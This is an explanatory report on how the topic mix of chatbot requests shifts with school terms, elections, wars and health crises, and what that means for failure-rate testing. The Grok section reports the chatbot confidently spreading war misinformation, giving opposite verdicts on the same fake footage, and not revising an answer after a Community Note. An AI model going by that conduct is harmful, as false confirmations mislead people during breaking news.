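Topic shares add up to 100%, so when students leave, every other topic takes a larger share of the remaining requests. Suppose that 19 of every 100 conversations in November are coursework and 81 are not. If the number of other conversations stays at 81 in February but their share rises to 88%, the total is 81/0.88, or about 92, of which 11 are coursework. Every other topic's share has been multiplied by 88/81, a rise of about 8.6%, with no increase in the number of conversations about any of those topics.

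The general rule is that when coursework's share changes from c to c′ and the volume of everything else stays the same, other shares are multiplied by

(1 − c′) / (1 − c)

The same arithmetic applies to failures. Suppose a failure occurs in 5 of every 10,000 conversations on other topics and never in coursework. Its overall rate is 4.05 in 10,000 in November and 4.4 in 10,000 in February. The number of failures is the same in both months, and the rate rises only because there are fewer coursework conversations to dilute it. For a failure that occurs only in coursework, the rate per conversation would fall by 37% and the number of cases by 42%.

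A developer can use this calculation to check whether another topic has really grown. *Anthropic Economic Index* (2025), an interactive viewer of Anthropic's data, shows that 46.0% of conversations in November were about work and 34.7% were personal. If the numbers of work and personal conversations had not changed, the fall in coursework would have raised these shares to about 50% and 38%. In February, they were about 46% and 42%. The personal share therefore rose by more than the fall in coursework can explain, while the work share stayed about the same despite that fall.

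The ratio of personal to work conversations gives the same result without any assumption about coursework, because the total cancels out. It rose about a fifth, from 0.75 to 0.91. New users are one likely reason. In February, 44% of the newest users' conversations were personal, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. Anthropic also found more questions about sports, and the Super Bowl took place during the sample week.

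In summer the effect could be larger than in February. OpenAI's counts suggest that American coursework messages fall to about 39% of their peak, but the company does not give the total number of messages, so the size of the effect depends on coursework's unknown share at the peak. The table assumes that the volume of all other messages stays the same:

| Coursework share at the term peak | Coursework share in summer | Rise in every other topic's share |
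|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 6% |
| 20% | 9% | 14% |
| 50% | 28% | 44% |
| 90% | 78% | 121% |

For a general chatbot with a coursework share of about 20%, the denominator effect is small compared with the eightfold rise in tax questions at the American filing deadline, but it can still mislead anyone looking for modest seasonal changes. For example, a 14% summer rise in the share of conversations about loneliness would not by itself be evidence of seasonal distress among young people.

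The last row describes a homework assistant that also receives some personal questions. In summer, personal questions rise from 10% to 22% of its messages, even if students ask as many of them as before. If the assistant handles personal questions worse than algebra, its failure rate per message will be highest when the fewest people are using it.

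## Election periods

Elections make up well under 1% of chatbot traffic for most of the year, far less than homework. A topic this small can grow several times over while the rest of the request mix barely changes, and figures from Anthropic and OpenAI show this happening around American elections.

### Company counts from 2024

Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of Claude's overall use that year but rose to just over 1% in the weeks before the American presidential election on 5 November, so the share at least doubled. Both figures cover all of Anthropic's products, including software that other businesses connect to Claude. They are not limited to American users, so traffic from elsewhere dilutes an American peak. If Americans produced a third of all use and the share in other countries stayed at 0.4%, an overall share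 of 1.1% would mean 2.5% among Americans, about six times the usual level. The baseline also includes activity related to the 2024 elections in India, Mexico, the United Kingdom, France and the European Union.

OpenAI published response counts rather than shares. When people asked ChatGPT where or how to vote in the United States, it directed them to CanIVote.org, an official source of voting information. In an update to *How OpenAI is approaching 2024 worldwide elections*, OpenAI (2024) reported that about 1 million responses gave this direction in the month before the election. Starting on Election Day, ChatGPT encouraged people who asked about results to check news agencies such as the Associated Press and Reuters. About 2 million responses included that message on Election Day and the day after.

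The first count averages about 33,000 responses per day and the second 1 million, or thirty times as many. This ratio does not measure the growth of any one kind of question, because the first count covers questions about how to vote, which people ask before the polls close, and the second covers questions about who won, which they ask afterwards. OpenAI did not publish a separate Election Day count of questions about how to vote, and the message about results did not exist before that day. Questions about how to vote had a ninefold peak if ChatGPT pointed to CanIVote.org 300,000 times on Election Day, but no peak if it did so 33,000 times.

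The counts still show a sharp peak in the two kinds of question combined. Even if all the CanIVote.org responses had come on one day, that day would only have matched the average of the two days of results. These questions' share of ChatGPT's traffic is unknown because OpenAI did not give the total number of responses.

A developer has years to prepare for an American presidential election but only weeks for a snap election. France called one in the summer of 2024, but Claude's training data ended in April, so the model could not give the new dates. Anthropic responded by telling users more clearly when the model's knowledge ended.

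### Primaries in eight American states

American states hold their primaries, the elections in which parties choose candidates, on different dates. Free Systems used the different dates to separate the effect of an election from national changes in Claude's use. It analyzed the monthly topic shares for April and May 2026 that Anthropic (2026) published with its *Cadences* report. "Politics and public record" made up about 0.5% of American conversations and ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing.

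Eleven states held congressional primaries in May. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic withholds a state's figure when it is based on too few conversations, and only eight of the eleven had figures on politics for both April and May. In those eight, politics rose from about 0.4% of conversations to 0.5%.

National news could have caused the same rise, so Free Systems compared these states with 22 that held their primaries after May. It subtracted the later states' change from the May states' change, a method called difference-in-differences, as in the comparison of countries on and off school holidays. The share barely changed in the later states, and the estimated effect is about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%. The rise from 0.4% to 0.5% is 25%, but the published shares are rounded. For example, an effect of 0.08 points on a share of 0.4% is a 20% rise and rounds to 0.1 points.

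A shared trend is more plausible here than in the school comparison, because American states have the same language and most of the same national news. Some of the later states held primaries in June, so their voters might already have been paying attention in May, but leaving those states out did not meaningfully change the estimate.

To check whether something other than the primaries had raised interest in current affairs in the May states, Free Systems looked at geopolitics, personal finance, news writing and news aggregation, and found no similar increase. It also repeated the calculation for 210 topics and ranked them by the result divided by its statistical uncertainty. Politics came third. If the primaries had no effect and politics were equally likely to take any place in the ranking, it would finish in the top three about 1.4% of the time.

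Ranking the topics helps because the usual formulas for statistical uncertainty are unreliable with only eight states, and the other topics have the same problem. The ranking does not rule out a different political cause, such as a dispute in one state's legislature. Oregon had the largest rise. It was apparently about 0.2 points, because Free Systems later uses Oregon's increase to take the national share from 0.5% to 0.7%. If the average gives every state equal weight, the other seven still rose by nearly 0.09 points on average, so Oregon alone did not produce the result.

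The estimate is probably too low, because interest was already high in April. Google searches for "primary election" had followed nearly the same trend in both groups of states, but by April they were higher in the states about to vote. If people were also asking Claude about the primaries by then, subtracting April's share removes part of the effect. For example, if politics would have made up 0.35% of conversations without any primary, and the primaries added 0.05 percentage points in April and 0.15 in May, the comparison would find only the difference of 0.1 points.

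The missing states may lower the estimate further. A state with too few political conversations to publish in April but enough in May drops out of the comparison, and its share probably rose. States with enough in April but too few in May also drop out, but a May primary makes this less likely.

The topic also includes public records, so a change in election questions produces a smaller proportional change in the topic as a whole. If a quarter of April's political conversations were about elections, an extra 0.1 percentage points would have doubled them, from 0.1% to 0.2% of all conversations.

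As with taxes, a monthly average hides the height of the peak. A 20% rise over the 31 days of May could come from a week at 1.9 times the usual share, three days at 3.1 times, or a single day at 7.2 times.

National figures would not have shown much either. If the eight states produced a fifth of American conversations, a rise of 0.1 percentage points there would add only 0.02 points to the national share.

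### The November 2026 midterms

Free Systems forecast that politics would reach about 0.7% of American conversations around the midterms. It assumed that the whole country would see Oregon's increase, because about 37% of Oregon's adults had voted in its primary, close to the 40% to 45% that Free Systems expected nationally in November. It described this as a crude calculation. The forecast may be too high, because Oregon had the largest increase of the eight states and the largest of several noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate. However, a general election gets far more national coverage than one state's primary, so the forecast could also be too low.

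Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations between American users and Claude's consumer app, from a week shortly before mid-October, for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. On Election Day, 3 November, the corresponding shares were about 10% and more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

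Election questions were therefore about ten times as common on Election Day as in the October week, while politics in the broad sense rose by only about 74%. Nearly all of the increase came from elections. Other political conversations went from 5.24% of the total to about 5%, which is what the denominator effect predicts if their number did not change:

5.24% × (1 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.0051) ≈ 5.0%

The October week was only about a month before the vote, so the rise over a quiet month may have been more than tenfold. Anthropic also reports that more people used Claude during these midterms than during any previous American election. Part of that increase comes from growth in Claude's user base.

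These figures do not test the forecast directly, because Free Systems predicted the share of conversations that were mainly about politics, while Anthropic's broad category includes any conversation that touched on politics and was already more than ten times as large in October. The narrower election figures allow a rough check. An extra 4.5 points on Election Day adds 0.15 points to the average for a 30-day month, which would raise Free Systems' usual 0.5% to about 0.65%. The days around it would need to add only another 0.05 points to reach the forecast. If both classifiers count the same election conversations, the forecast was about right or too low.

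OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes new features but gives no usage figures to compare with OpenAI's counts from 2024. One feature shows live vote counts from the Associated Press in ChatGPT, which sent people elsewhere for results in 2024. This may lead more people to ask ChatGPT for results, so even comparable usage figures for 2026 would not separate a change in interest from the effect of the new feature.

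### Changes in what voters ask

Most election conversations in the logs are requests for information. In about two-thirds of those with Claude in 2024, people asked it to explain or analyse politics, policies, current events or voting data. In the October 2026 sample, people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American conversations, or one in 50 of those about elections. Similarly, Free Systems found in the spring that nearly half of political conversations ended in an explanation and only 3% in advice or a recommendation.

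News reports give more space to voters who want help choosing. *‘Who should I vote for?’*, a New York Times story that ran under that title in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes a Californian who faced 61 candidates for governor. The voter uploaded the ballot to Claude, asked for candidates with values similar to their own, and finished voting in less than half an hour. A Baltimore voter photographed a ballot before the Maryland primary and used Claude's summary to fill it out on the spot.

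Such interviews cannot show how common this use is, but they suggest that it happens after people receive their ballots, since they need a ballot to photograph. Anthropic also found that midterm voters were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures than in better-known contests. Requests for advice may therefore have become more common after the October sample.

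A failure-rate test on election questions from early October could miss much of the change in what voters ask over the election period. Voters need different information about a registration deadline, a little-known judge and a partial vote count. Hardly anyone asks about the results before the polls close, but in 2024 ChatGPT gave about 2 million responses to questions about them in two days.

### Surveys of voters

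Percentages are much higher in surveys than in the logs. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 21% of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue.

Estimates of how many adults have used AI for election-related information depend heavily on the survey question. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites surveys in which the share ranged from 8% (Pew Research Center) to 40% (National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center). These figures may leave out people who read AI summaries in search engines, which 65% of Americans say they encounter at least sometimes.

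Other surveys covered intentions or politics in general. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May 2026 Change Research survey of 1,892 people, weighted to represent registered voters. About 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. In March, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* found that roughly 56% of adults never used chatbots to learn about politics. The remaining 44% could include people who had asked about a new law but never about an election.

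These percentages are shares of people, not of conversations. A person who asks one election question all year counts as much in a survey as one who asks every day. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to the Pew figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). If everyone in AP-NORC's 21% belongs to that half, about 42 in every 100 chatbot users ask about the election. Suppose each of those 100 users has 100 conversations during the autumn, and 42 of them each have two about the election. The election then accounts for 84 of 10,000 conversations, or 0.84%.

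A topic's share of conversations can also differ from its share of requests. NPR describes a graphic designer who spent hours one September evening going over a ballot with ChatGPT. This could count as one conversation, but every message would count as a request. If election conversations are longer than average, Anthropic's figures understate the topic's share of requests.

### The size of an election peak

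The published increases range from a fifth to about tenfold:

| Source | Period | Topic | Share compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free Systems | May 2026, eight states | Politics and public record | About 1.2 times |
| Anthropic | Weeks before the 2024 presidential election | Election-related activity | More than 2 times |
| Anthropic | Election Day 2026 | Politics, broadly defined | About 1.7 times |
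| Anthropic | Election Day 2026 | Elections or voting | About 10 times |

Much of the difference can come from the length of the period. One day at ten times the usual share raises the average of an otherwise ordinary 30-day period by only 30%. The May primaries had a similar effect, although a primary probably has a smaller peak spread over more days. A peak on Election Day cannot explain the 2024 rise, because that figure covers the weeks before the vote. Interest in the presidential election must have stayed high for longer, at about twice its usual level or more.

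The single-day peak matters most for a failure-rate bound. If the developer's 30,000 clean tests had come from Anthropic's October week, about 153 would have been on elections, so the failure rate on that topic could be as high as 1.9%. With elections at 5% of traffic on Election Day, the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 for the October week to about 10 in 10,000 for that day. Over a full year of equal daily volume, the same peak adds about 0.01 percentage points to the topic's average share, too little to visibly change an annual bound.

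## Wars, attacks and breaking news in public requests to Grok

Wars and attacks usually come without warning, and companies that run private chatbots have published little about what users ask when one begins. When Israel and Iran fought in June 2025, MPR News' *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* noted that chatbot makers had not shared figures on how often people used their products to follow the news.

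The main open record comes from Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Since March 2025, users have been able to tag @grok under someone's post and ask about it. The questions and replies are public and timestamped, so outsiders can count them and see which post prompted them. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 such exchanges from the first three months. About 80% of the questions were replies in an existing thread, so most people were reacting to something already on X.

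### Requests on ordinary days

*Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) counted posts that tagged Grok between 15 August and 17 November 2025. There were about 23,200 an hour on average, or 557,000 a day, and Grok replied to 62% of them. An automatic classifier labelled 51% of a sample of answered requests as seeking general information and 21.7% as asking for a fact-check.

Daily volume stayed fairly constant except for one sharp rise, from 27 August to 1 September. In the last seven days of August, users tagged Grok 7.1 million times, about 1.8 times the average rate for the whole period. Mei and colleagues could not establish the cause, but Grok's account posted a marketing video on 27 August that drew more than 78 million views. A spike in total volume may therefore be unrelated to the news.

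Renault, Mosleh and Rand's *@Grok Is This True?* has the largest count of fact-checking requests, covering those made in English to the Grok and Perplexity bots on X. An early version gives 1,671,841 requests between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, cite a later version that gives 1,555,275, or about 6,400 a day over eight months.

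Demand was growing. Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of replies that tagged Grok in January and February 2026 and contained one of four phrases, such as "is this true". The 47,899 requests in their sample scale up to about 8,100 a day, even though they searched for fewer phrases than Renault and colleagues and left out Perplexity. Comparing a war in 2026 with an ordinary week in 2025 would include this growth as well as the effect of the war.

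### The effect of a war on traffic

The clearest measured peak comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Mentions of Grok rose to 1.8 million that day, 42% above the daily average of 1.27 million, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. Some of this increase probably came from greater use of X overall. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that usage of X reached a record high on 1 March, and then that 2 March had passed it.

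A rise of 42% in total volume can hide a much larger rise in one topic. Bobek and colleagues found that war came up in 9.5% of exchanges with Grok in the spring of 2025. Suppose that it had the same share on ordinary days in early 2026, and that all 530,000 additional mentions on 28 February were about the war. Its share of that day's mentions would then be

(0.095 × 1.27 + 0.53) / 1.8 ≈ 0.36

On these assumptions, war questions became 5.4 times as numerous and their share of traffic rose 3.8-fold.

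The Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council, a Washington policy group, used a monitoring tool to collect Grok's posts from 12 to 15 June 2025, around the start of the Israel-Iran war. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 flagged nearly 130,000 of about 450,000 posts as related to the conflict. That is 29%, about three times the spring figure of 9.5%. Israel's first strikes came on 13 June, so traffic on 12 June was nearly ordinary. If war had its usual 9.5% share that day and volume was equal on all four days, its share on the other three averaged 35%.

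This is close to the estimate for 2026, but the match is partly luck. DFRLab set the classifier to count indirect references too, such as mentions of Hamas or regional tensions, while Bobek and colleagues used a different model and a general "war" label. The spring figure also includes every other war that people discussed, so questions about Israel and Iran must have more than tripled.

The rise can be far steeper for a narrower subject. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted the replies in which Grok mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organisation. There were 3 on 27 February, 147 on 28 February, the first day of the war, and 214 on 1 March. That is a 49-fold increase in one day, but a baseline of three is too small for a reliable ratio. The counts also depend on what Factnameh had published, since Grok could not cite a fact-check that did not yet exist.

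These mentions fell almost as quickly. Grok had mentioned Factnameh 560 times by the ceasefire on 8 April, and at least 64% of those mentions came in the war's first two days. The other 38 days had at most 199, or about five a day, so the rush of questions that led Grok to this one fact-checker was mostly over in days. The dominant story was a missile strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab on the first day of the war.

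There is less data on requests about other attacks. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) says that Grok confidently spread misinformation about the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney and the killing of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, but does not give the number of requests about either. Wack and Warren's sample covers the weeks around Pretti's death in January 2026, but they report topics only for the full two months. War and geopolitics was the largest named topic, at 15.5% of questioned posts. The sample ends on the day the Iran war began.

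### Contradictory answers about the same footage

War also changes what people ask Grok. In DFRLab's data, nearly 50% of Grok's posts about the conflict dealt with verification and misinformation, such as whether a video was real. Jones's Euronews article on the same research, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot struggled to fact-check Israel-Iran war, report says*, puts the proportion at around a third. Both figures are well above the 17.8% of requests that Bobek and colleagues labelled as verification in the spring.

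DFRLab examined Grok's replies about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, which drew more than 6.8 million views. The uploader presented it as Ben Gurion Airport near Tel Aviv. Users tagged Grok under the video 353 times and received 312 replies. Before X displayed a correction, 31% of the replies confirmed that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport, and another 3% accepted the damage but placed it elsewhere. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the same footage within a minute. Some replies cited the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", but the only text in the video was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

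If each reply had an independent 31% chance of confirming the video, two people who asked before the correction would have received opposite verdicts about 43% of the time (2 × 0.31 × 0.69). A tester who asked Grok once would have had a 69% chance of seeing no failure.

Real news can make a model more likely to accept a fake as real. When users asked about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok called it real several times, relying on accurate reports of Iranian strikes from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those reports confirmed the strikes but not the footage. This is one way the failure rate within a topic could rise during a war, since the same fake would have had less support in a week without strikes.

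Grok's replies could also be consistent. One post claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. DFRLab found that Grok, in more than 170 replies about the post, always answered that it could not verify the claim.

In 2026, Grok both accepted false footage and rejected real footage. RTÉ reports that it described a fire at Glasgow's Central Station as a burning building in Tel Aviv. It also dismissed a real video of burning drainage canals in Tehran as footage of a 2017 wildfire in California. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* found that the language of the question could change the answer. When asked in English about an apparently AI-generated video of falling missiles, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel, but when asked in Arabic, it linked the video to Gaza. Grok also gave the wrong location for real images, placing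 video of the Minab school strike in Pakistan and pictures of the victims' graves in Indonesia.

Journalists and fact-checkers picked these cases because the answers were wrong, so the cases show what kinds of failure occur but not how often. Renault and colleagues provide a broader measure. In the later version of their study, which Wack and Warren cite, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The gap was wider in the early version, which used 100 posts (54.5% against 64.0%).

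These percentages measure agreement, not accuracy. When two professionals rate a post differently, Grok must disagree with at least one of them. With 188 posts, chance alone could move Grok's figure by about 7 points either way, so the 1.4-point gap is no evidence of a difference. The figures also do not compare war footage with other posts, so they cannot show whether Grok's answers got worse when the fighting began.

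### Answers before a correction appears

Volunteers on X write corrections to posts, called Community Notes, and X displays a note once enough raters with differing histories find it helpful. Wack and Warren found that Grok replied after a median of 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok about the same post. Only 3.3% of the posts that users asked Grok about had a displayed note, and in only 5.7% of those cases the note was visible before anyone asked Grok.

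Bobek and colleagues found a similar order in the spring of 2025, though both replies and notes were slower. Grok's median reply took 2.68 minutes, and the first helpful note came a median of 21 hours after the post. Users typically asked for verification about six hours after a post appeared, so for roughly 15 hours Grok answered without a note to draw on.

The delay matters because Grok uses the notes. Under the airport video, Grok began citing the new note within about a minute of the earliest screenshot that showed one, and 67 of its replies cited the note and called the video inauthentic. Its answers became more accurate, though some still described the footage as real. A tester who collected questions about the video the next day, with the note in place, would have measured a lower failure rate than early users experienced.

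A Community Note does not always lead Grok to correct its answer. Under the video of the Tehran fires, Bier told Grok to revise its answer to agree with the note, but Grok replied that the clip still matched the California wildfire.

### Many requests about one post

The 353 requests under the airport video all concerned one claim. The uploader had already tagged Grok and received a reply that contradicted the post, but others kept asking, possibly in part because they hadn't seen that reply. Mei and colleagues found that half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours.

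Random samples make this repetition look milder than it is. Wack and Warren's 47,899 requests concern 39,186 posts, an average of only 1.22 per post. But they sampled one request in ten, and most posts with a single request dropped out. If every post had received k requests, the average number in the sample for each post that appeared would be

0.1 × k / (1 − 0.9^k)

This equals 1.22 when k is 5. The true numbers are surely much less even, with most posts getting one or two requests and a few getting hundreds.

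Grok also judged posts false more often when they attracted repeated requests. Wack and Warren found that Grok judged 51.4% of posts true when each post was counted once, but only 46.9% when every request was counted. A failure rate counted by request describes what users receive, because an error on a post with 300 requests can reach 300 people.

The uncertainty in that rate depends more on the number of different posts than on the number of replies. If the 170 consistent replies about Qaani were independent draws from all questions about the war, and all were correct, the rule of three would put the failure rate at no more than 1.8%. But they all concern one rumour, so they provide almost no evidence about how Grok would handle the next fake video. A bound that counts them as 170 independent tests will usually be too low.

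### Gaps in the public record

Counts of Grok's replies can understate a peak in requests. DFRLab collected Grok's own posts, so its data omit requests that received no reply. If Grok answers a smaller proportion of requests during a surge, replies will rise less than requests. Wack and Warren report that X now lets only paying subscribers receive replies when demand is high, which was not the case when they collected their data. In a future war, replies could therefore level off while requests keep rising, and the people who receive them would be a different group from those on an ordinary day.

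Deletions also remove evidence. By August 2026, 11.5% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample had disappeared or become private. Grok's first reply about the Glasgow fire is also gone. If people delete posts more often after someone exposes them as false, a later sample will contain too few of the hardest cases.

Some requests are not sincere questions. Wack and Warren's classifier labelled 24.4% of requests as rhetorical or as containing no question, for example when a user tags Grok to mock the person who posted. Renault and colleagues excluded only about 5% of answers as humorous, so the proportion depends heavily on the definition. Counting mocking requests overstates how many people want to know whether a claim is true, but a failure rate for Grok's traffic should still include them because Grok may answer them wrongly too.

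The posts that people ask Grok about are unusually prominent. In Mei and colleagues' sample, the opening post of a conversation had a median of 39,304 views, and DFRLab's airport and Qaani cases each had millions. Viral war footage probably includes more deliberate fakes than the material people bring to a private chatbot. A user who wants to know whether an airport is open also has less reason to ask in public under a stranger's post.

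Grok's errors may not carry over to other models either. MPR News describes a small test in which reporters sent images and videos from the 2025 war to three other chatbots. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that one image did not come from the current conflict but linked it to the wrong military operation. Claude said it could not authenticate the material.

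## Medical and self-harm requests: chatbot figures and indirect evidence

People have little reason to ask about a symptom or suicidal thoughts in a public thread, so posts that tag Grok are little help in studying these requests. Companies have released one month of health conversations and a few one-off estimates of how often users mention suicide. Evidence on seasonal and event-driven changes comes mostly from search engines, helplines and hospitals, whose users and purposes differ from those of a chatbot.

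### Health questions by hour and device

*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev et al., 2026) analyses a random sample of more than 500,000 health and fitness conversations from January 2026. The sample is worldwide, with about 22% from the United States, and excludes business and school accounts. An automatic classifier sorted the conversations by purpose. General information made up 40.7%, questions about symptoms 10.9%, and emotional wellbeing 3.9%.

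*Health Check*, a companion post by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, reports that emotional wellbeing made up 3.4% of health conversations in the morning and daytime, 4.3% in the evening and 5.2% at night. The share rose 53% from morning to night. Questions about symptoms also became more common at night.

Part of the rise could come from a change of device. Emotional wellbeing was 75% more common on phones than on desktop computers, and people use phones more at night. Suppose that phones went from 40% of health conversations in the morning to 70% at night, while the share on each device stayed the same. The overall share of emotional wellbeing would then rise by 17%:

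(1 + 0.75 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.75 × 0.4) ≈ 1.17

People also do less office and academic work at night. Academic research and medical paperwork together make up 21.4% of the health conversations. If both disappeared at night, every other category's share would rise by about 27%, only half the observed increase. People therefore probably ask more about their emotions at night, relative to other health questions.

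Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that people have more time to reflect in the evening and fewer professionals to turn to. They also cite earlier research in which negative mood rose through the day. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of chatbot use in mental health crises, cites an analysis of death records from 35 American states that found suicide risk peaks at night. But "emotional wellbeing" in the Copilot study also includes stress at work, routines for building resilience, and advice on supporting a child or friend, and the study gives no separate figure for self-harm.

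This study covers only January, so it can't show whether the share of emotional questions varies by season. The 3.9% it found could be the year's highest share or its lowest. Costa-Gomes and colleagues warn that New Year's resolutions may have raised the number of fitness questions. Even with a full year of data, a cycle that follows the weather would look weaker in a worldwide total, because the total combines northern winter with southern summer.

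### OpenAI's estimates of conversations about suicide

The most detailed company figures on suicide come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users then, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people a week. For comparison, about 5% of all ChatGPT messages concern health, according to an OpenAI figure quoted in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*.

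The share of users who have such conversations depends on the length of the period. The weekly share of 0.15% would stay about the same over a year if the same people had them every week, but it could approach 7.8% (52 × 0.15%) of a fixed group of weekly users if different people had them each week. The share of messages does not grow with the length of the period, and it is closer to a topic share than the share of users is.

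If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, the developer's 30,000 random tests would include about 15 such messages. Fifteen tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18% on these messages.

OpenAI describes the figures as its best current estimates and warns that small differences in measurement can change them considerably. Its system has to flag some irrelevant conversations to find most of the relevant ones, and these false alarms make peaks in a rare topic look smaller.

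The definition of a mental health conversation matters even more. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, classified 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat. In 0.21% of them, an identifiable real person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem, but 4.90% had at least some mental health content. A company that switched from the narrow definition to the broad one between spring and summer would report an apparent seasonal rise of about 23-fold, even if the conversations themselves had not changed.

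The broad figure of 4.90% is also uncertain. In a check against human reviewers, the classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of unrelated conversations. If it did so throughout the collection, false alarms alone could account for the whole figure. McBain and colleagues do not break down their results by date. The narrow definition covered 1,317 conversations, or about 55 a month if they were spread evenly over two years. A monthly count of that size would usually vary by up to a quarter in either direction by chance alone, which is enough to hide a modest seasonal change.

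### The lack of weekly or monthly figures

No company appears to have published the rate of suicide or self-harm conversations by week or month. OpenAI has since planned a feature that lets adults name someone to notify when they may need support, but this does not show how the rate changes over the year. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI data on changes over time, but its categories, such as writing and practical advice, are too broad to track self-harm.

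Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude.ai that flags possible suicidal thoughts and displays a banner with sources of help, such as the 988 Lifeline in the United States and Canada and Samaritans in the United Kingdom. In describing the system, Anthropic does not say how often the banner appears. The classifier also flags fiction about suicide, so a count of banners would include requests from writers as well as from people in crisis.

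In August 2026, the nonprofit Transluce released a dataset on how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, along with an evaluation based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reported that, for the evaluation, the companies behind the two chatbots scanned one week of user chats and passed on anonymised patterns. One week of chats can make simulated users more realistic but cannot show how conversations in December differ from those in July.

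Companies have enough traffic to publish a monthly series. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, a random sample of one million would contain about 500 of them. Two such samples would be just large enough to detect a 14% difference between months if the messages were independent. Several messages often come from one conversation, so the samples would need to be larger, but ChatGPT has easily enough traffic for that. Tech Policy Press attributes much of the lack of data on AI and mental health to deliberate secrecy by large technology companies. California will require operators of companion chatbots to report crisis referrals, but only as annual totals.

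### Search engines

Search records cover several years, so they can show seasonal patterns. In *Seasonality in Seeking Mental Health Information on Google*, Ayers, Althouse and colleagues (2013) studied mental health searches in the United States and Australia from 2006 to 2010. After separating the yearly cycle from longer trends, they found that these searches were 14% more common in winter than in summer in the United States and 11% more common in Australia. The cycle was larger for searches about suicide, which fell by about a quarter in American summers.

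Australia's winter runs from June to August, so a worldwide news cycle or a habit tied to particular calendar months cannot explain both results. But both countries have their longest school holiday in summer, so stress during term could still contribute, although Ayers and colleagues rejected academic interest as the cause. Google's public search data measure a query's share of all searches, so the denominator effect applies to them too.

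The same approach can measure the effect of an event. In March 2017, Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama series about a teenager's suicide. In *Internet Searches for Suicide Following the Release of 13 Reasons Why* (2017), Ayers, Althouse and colleagues used American searches from before the release to forecast search volume without it. Over the next 19 days, searches that mentioned suicide were 19% above the forecast, or roughly 900,000 to 1.5 million additional searches. The largest daily excess was 44%. Searches for helplines and prevention rose, as did searches that suggested suicidal thoughts.

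The study period ended on 18 April because news of a well-known athlete's death the next day could also have increased searches. The study cannot show how many searchers were in distress, since viewers, parents and journalists also looked for information. If suicide-related requests to a chatbot rose by the same 19% for 19 days, the yearly average would rise by only about 1%.

Medical searches can change much faster. In *Internet Searches for Unproven COVID-19 Therapies in the United States*, Liu, Caputi and colleagues (2020) tracked searches about buying two malaria drugs after public figures promoted them as COVID-19 treatments. Searches about buying chloroquine were 442% above the expected level, and those about buying hydroxychloroquine were 1,389% above it. A similar rise in questions to a chatbot might barely change the share of its traffic classed under a broad "medication" topic,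 even though many of the questions in that topic would now be about an unproven treatment.

### Helplines and emergency visits

Helplines record people who seek support, including for problems other than suicide. The Trevor Project, which runs a crisis service for LGBTQ young people in the United States, reported that contacts rose by nearly 700% on 6 November 2024, the day after the presidential election, compared with the preceding weeks. This figure covers all contacts to one organisation whose users had particular reasons to worry about the result, so it does not provide an estimate for suicide-related requests to a general chatbot.

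Brülhart, Klotzbücher and colleagues (2021), in *Mental health concerns during the COVID-19 pandemic as revealed by helpline calls*, assembled records of 8 million calls from 19 countries. Call volume peaked six weeks after the initial outbreak, at 35% above its earlier level. Most of the additional calls concerned fear and loneliness, and the share of calls involving suicidal thoughts fell. The number of calls about suicide would still have risen at the peak unless their share fell by more than 26%.

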